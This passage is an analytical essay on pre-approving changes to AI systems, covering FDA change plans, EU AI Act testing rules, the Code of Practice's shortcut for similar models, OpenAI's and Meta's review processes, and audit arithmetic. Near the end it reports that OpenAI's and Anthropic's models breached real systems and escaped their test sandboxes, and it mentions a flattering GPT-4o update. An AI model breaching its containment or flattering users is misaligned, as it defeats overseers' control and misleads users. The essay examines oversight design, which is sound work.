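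The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan lists the expected changes and explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each new version. It also assesses the risks, including the combined effect of all the changes. If the FDA authorises the device together with the plan, the manufacturer can later make any listed change without applying again, as long as the change passes its test.

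Suppose a hospital program detects 85% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without sepsis. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain the program every year on records from more hospitals, if each new version does at least as well on both measures. A version that catches 88% of cases but raises false alarms for 14% of patients without sepsis would fail because it does worse on the second measure. A version that also chose the antibiotic would have a new purpose, so the manufacturer would have to submit a new application.

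The manufacturer runs these tests itself, but it must keep records that FDA inspectors can read, and departing from the plan may break the law. The arrangement suits sepsis alarms because doctors broadly agree on what a good alarm does. No comparable agreement exists on how to test whether a chatbot makes people dependent, so a manufacturer with a similar plan for a companion app could easily end up testing whatever was easiest to measure.

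### Real-world tests in the European Union

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets a company test a high-risk AI system on people before putting it on the market. The Act's high-risk category includes systems for hiring staff, marking exams and deciding who gets public benefits. The company sends a test plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval.

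A test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent after learning about the test's purpose, its length and their right to refuse. The main exception to the consent rule is for police tests where asking would ruin the test. Participants can leave without giving a reason and have their data deleted, and the company must be able to reverse or ignore the system's decisions about them. Inspectors can visit unannounced, and the authority can suspend a test.

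Approval by silence keeps applications from waiting indefinitely, but it also lets a test begin before anyone has read the plan. If an authority has enough staff to read 20 plans a month and receives 30, ten tests could start each month without anyone having read their plans. A better default would be to count silence as approval only when a failure would do little harm.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk systems. The Commission's proposal kept the consent rules and the 30-day default, and would have extended the testing route to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The exact scope in the final text may differ. Either way, an ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system, so a company normally needs no test plan under Article 60 to try a warmer version of a companion chatbot on half its European users.

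### Models similar to one already assessed

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a lighter assessment when a new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. Companies can follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

The developer first needs a "safe reference model", which must either have passed the full assessment or have already been on the market when the code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

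The new model must meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause the harm. It must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or small gains that don't materially add to the risk. The developer must also not know of any difference in its design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

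If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators. It doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model either, according to *AI Act Documents*, an online edition of the code. This saves a lot of work, since Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluating most of the risks.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, they need little further work. This is sensible because the largest model is usually the most capable. The approach is harder to defend when the model used for comparison dates from before July 2025, because it may never have had the full assessment.

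The rule has two good features. First, the developer has to compare the new model with the reference, so it can't just show that each version is close to the one before. Second, the rule requires a separate comparison for each risk. A version with a longer memory might be no better at biology than the reference but much better at manipulating people, one of the four risks every developer under the code must assess. The shortcut would cover biological weapons but not manipulation.

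Its weakest part is the provision for a reference that turns out to be unsafe. The developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. At the speed of releases in 2026, most users could have moved to a newer model by then.

### OpenAI's tests for frequent updates

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works partly like a pre-approved plan, although the company doesn't call it one. OpenAI sets the warning scores for its automated tests in advance and can reuse safeguards it has already tested. It thought most releases might need few new safeguards. A smaller or fine-tuned copy of a model that was below the High level ordinarily needs no extra protection, unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly.

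OpenAI also planned periodic deep dives to check that its automated tests were still accurate. A test that predicted danger well for one generation of models may predict it badly for the next.

In its compliance document of May 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "may from time to time" run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. The European code, by contrast, requires developers to run such tests at set points and to justify their choice of points in writing.

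Automated tests suit frequent updates because a company can run them overnight. But they find only the faults that someone thought to test for, so they missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta has probably applied written rules to more product decisions than any AI laboratory. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, that in spring 2025 the company began rolling out its plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, had told staff in March that the aim was to "simplify decision-making".

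Several current and former employees objected. A former executive said that faster launches with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" would create higher risks. An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible", because the reviewers' job was to imagine how things could go wrong. Another former employee thought it self-defeating, since outsiders examine every Meta launch and regularly find problems that the company should have taken more seriously. The last objection is the most practical, because users may be the first to find a problem that reviewers miss.

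Meta defended the plan as limited to low-risk decisions, and Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, accused NPR of mischaracterising it. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said, according to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In his account, people write rules in advance and software applies them. For example, the software might check a new product against rules for deleting data. Anything it flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person.

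Sherman's distinction is fair for data deletion, because software can check whether a product erases records after 90 days. But he also confirmed that product teams would get an instant decision after filling in a questionnaire, and named youth protection and AI governance among the first areas for the new process. No written rule can settle whether a new feature will keep teenagers awake at night. The process is only as good as how reliably it detects such questions, which depends on what the product team wrote in the questionnaire.

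The plan was different in the European Union, where an internal announcement said that decisions about products and data would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. This suggests that Meta could control launches more closely where regulators demanded it.

Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Protti told staff that moving away from "bespoke, manual reviews" had made the results more accurate and reliable. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026), Protti wrote that by March 2026 AI was doing a first pass in most cases, while experts checked its accuracy and handled the hardest questions. He described a culture in which manual work is "the fallback — not the default".

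Meta carries out tens of thousands of these reviews a year, so some automation was probably inevitable. Software can also be more consistent than a tired reviewer, and it can catch a fault while engineers are still writing the code. But Protti gives no figures for how many risky launches the system caught or missed, or how often auditors disagreed with it. Without those figures, nobody outside Meta can tell whether he or his former colleagues are right.

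### A generic protocol for a chatbot's tone

Suppose a company wants to run frequent small tests of how its chatbot sounds. It asks an outside ethics board to review one generic protocol with the following limits.

- The company may change the wording, warmth and length of answers, but not the model, its memory, its tools or what it refuses to do.
- Each test may involve up to 20,000 adults who have agreed to join short tests of the chatbot's style and can leave at any time.
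- Half of them get the new style, and nobody joins more than two tests a year.
- A test lasts 14 days, after which everyone returns to the ordinary version.
- The company stops if flattery rises more than two percentage points above its level in the last version that the board fully reviewed. It doesn't start at all if the new style does worse on a fixed set of 500 conversations about crises such as suicidal thoughts.

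Before each test, the company files a one-page description. A board member replies within two working days, and the test can't begin until she does. The protocol expires after six months, or earlier if the company replaces the underlying model.

The company then proposes three changes.

| Limit | Shorter answers | Longer memory | Extension to teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of change | Allowed | Not allowed | No change to the software |
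| Participants | Allowed | Their consent doesn't cover the stored details | Not allowed |
| Duration | Long enough | Too short to see the likely harm | Possibly too short |
| Outcomes | Covered, including crises | Dependence and privacy not covered | Limits chosen for adults |
| Decision | Two-day check | Full review | Full review |

The shorter answers would average 120 words instead of 200, and a chatbot that has to be brief may leave out the number of a crisis line. If the current version gives suitable contacts in 490 of the 500 crisis conversations and the short version in only 465, the change fails before any participant sees it. The company could exempt those conversations from the word limit and resubmit the change. The review relies heavily on the fixed test because a reviewer with a one-page form might never think of this problem.

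With the second change, the chatbot would remember personal details for a year, including what people had told it about their health and their friends. The product team might still call this a matter of tone, since the answers would sound more personal. Any attachment would probably grow over months, and a two-week test would likely find that people enjoyed being remembered. The board could instead approve a separate three-month study with weekly questions about dependence and a plan for deleting the stored details.

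Extending the system to teenagers doesn't change the software, so a reviewer who compared only the code would miss that the company would need parents' permission, a different crisis plan and probably lower limits on flattery. A change review therefore has to cover who will use the system and for what, as well as what the engineers changed.

Several changes that each look harmless can together exceed the limit on flattery. If flattery occurs in about 10% of conversations, and the company samples one conversation from each of 10,000 people per group, it can reliably detect a rise of about 1.2 percentage points. It would miss a rise of 0.8 points about half the time. Three changes of that size add up to 2.4 points, which is over the limit and would almost certainly show up in a comparison with the last fully reviewed version. For that comparison, the company must keep a small group of users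 on that version.

The protocol can't rule out rare harms. If none of the 10,000 people given the new style suffers a particular serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. The protocol should therefore cover only changes that reviewers already have good reason to consider harmless.

### What audits add

Some teams will file a change in the wrong category, by mistake or to save time. Auditors can look for these cases by checking approvals at random. If they check a fraction a of all approvals, they miss any one misfiled case with probability 1 − a and all k misfiled cases with probability (1 − a)^k. Their chance of catching at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − a)^k.

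| Share of approvals audited | 1 misfiled case | 5 cases | 10 cases | 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

A 10% audit thus has a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten misfiled cases, though on average it catches only one. The formula holds only if auditors recognise every misfiled case they review. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 40%, the same as for a 5% audit that misses none of the misfiled cases it reviews.

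The response to the first discovery matters more than the discovery itself. If auditors find one of a team's ten misfiled changes and then read all of the team's recent approvals, they may find most of the other nine. The penalty also has to be large enough to change behaviour. Suppose a team saves three weeks by misfiling a change and has a 10% chance of being caught. It gains 2.7 weeks on average before any penalty, so misfiling is worthwhile unless the penalty for getting caught exceeds 27 weeks. The company could impose a penalty of roughly that size by sending the team's next ten changes through full review, which adds three weeks to each.

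If auditors check 200 random approvals and find none misfiled, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all approvals are misfiled. Out of 2,000 approvals, up to about 30 could still be misfiled.

A large company can afford to audit 10% of its automated reviews. If Meta carried out 30,000 reviews a year and automated 90% of them, that would mean 2,700 audits, or about 11 every working day. But audits usually happen after a change has reached users. A company should therefore have a person check every change that involves children, health or stored conversations before launch, and use random audits for the rest.

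### The case for and against pre-approval

Pre-approval lets reviewers spend their limited time on the changes that need close review. Suppose a team has 4,000 hours a year to review 1,000 changes. If it treats them all alike, each gets four hours. If 800 are small and take half an hour each, the other 200 can get 18 hours each, which is enough to read transcripts, question the engineers and ask for another test.

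Reviewers can also think more calmly before a particular launch is at stake, when nobody yet has a popular new version to defend.

These gains depend on sorting the changes correctly. If 5% of the 800 "small" changes are risky, 40 risky changes get half an hour each instead of the four hours they would have had under equal treatment. The sponsor (the company or research team behind the change) usually does the sorting. It knows the change best, but it also gains the most from calling it small.

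New capabilities are an even harder problem, because they can undermine an approval that was reasonable at the time. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it "should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". Sandboxing means running a model in an isolated environment. Anthropic also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

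OpenAI then suspended research that it had already allowed, as a good protocol would require. This was disruptive, and Constantin reported that OpenAI's safety lead said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". A company that had written the conditions for suspension in advance could probably have acted before an attack forced it to.

### Conditions for meaningful oversight

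Pre-approval provides meaningful oversight only if reviewers see the relevant facts before people are exposed, can still refuse, and learn what happened afterwards. The first requirement is a narrow protocol whose limits an outsider can check. A limit such as "no change to memory, and adults only" is clear enough, but "minor changes to tone" is too vague. Emergency health research offers some evidence for narrow protocols, since committees reviewed narrow and familiar plans fastest, but nobody has measured whether those fast reviews missed more problems than slow ones.

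Someone other than the sponsor should also confirm that a change fits the pre-approval before anyone is exposed to it. The argument for this is mostly common sense about incentives, supported by former employees' accounts of box-checking at Meta. There is no good public estimate of how often teams misfile their changes. The reviewer must also be able to block a change. The evidence for this is better, though it consists of individual cases. The Zurich committee's advice did not stop the Reddit experiment, and Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board had reviewed it.

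The company should compare each change with the last version that had a full review. The case for this condition is mainly arithmetic, which is reliable as long as the company measures the right thing. The GPT-4o update is a real example of changes that looked useful separately but combined badly.

An approval should end on a fixed date, or sooner if the model gains an important new ability or a safeguard fails. Events in 2026 support this condition more strongly than the others, because two leading laboratories found that their models had escaped the limits of tests the laboratories had set up themselves. How long an approval should last is a guess, but six months seems reasonable for one covering a chatbot's tone and far too long for one covering a model that can attack computer systems.

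Reviewers also need to hear about harm quickly. Under the European code, a developer that learns its model was involved in serious harm to someone's physical or mental health has to report it within 15 days. A 14-day test would end before that report was due, so the board should hear within a day or two. The bigger difficulty is that many users never report harm, so the company has to look for it.

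Finally, the company should audit cases at random, publish the results and penalise teams that misfile. The formula shows how likely an audit is to catch a misfiled case, but not whether audits make teams more honest. Meta already audits its automated decisions, and could help answer that question by publishing how many it checked each year, how many the auditors would have decided differently, and what it did about those.
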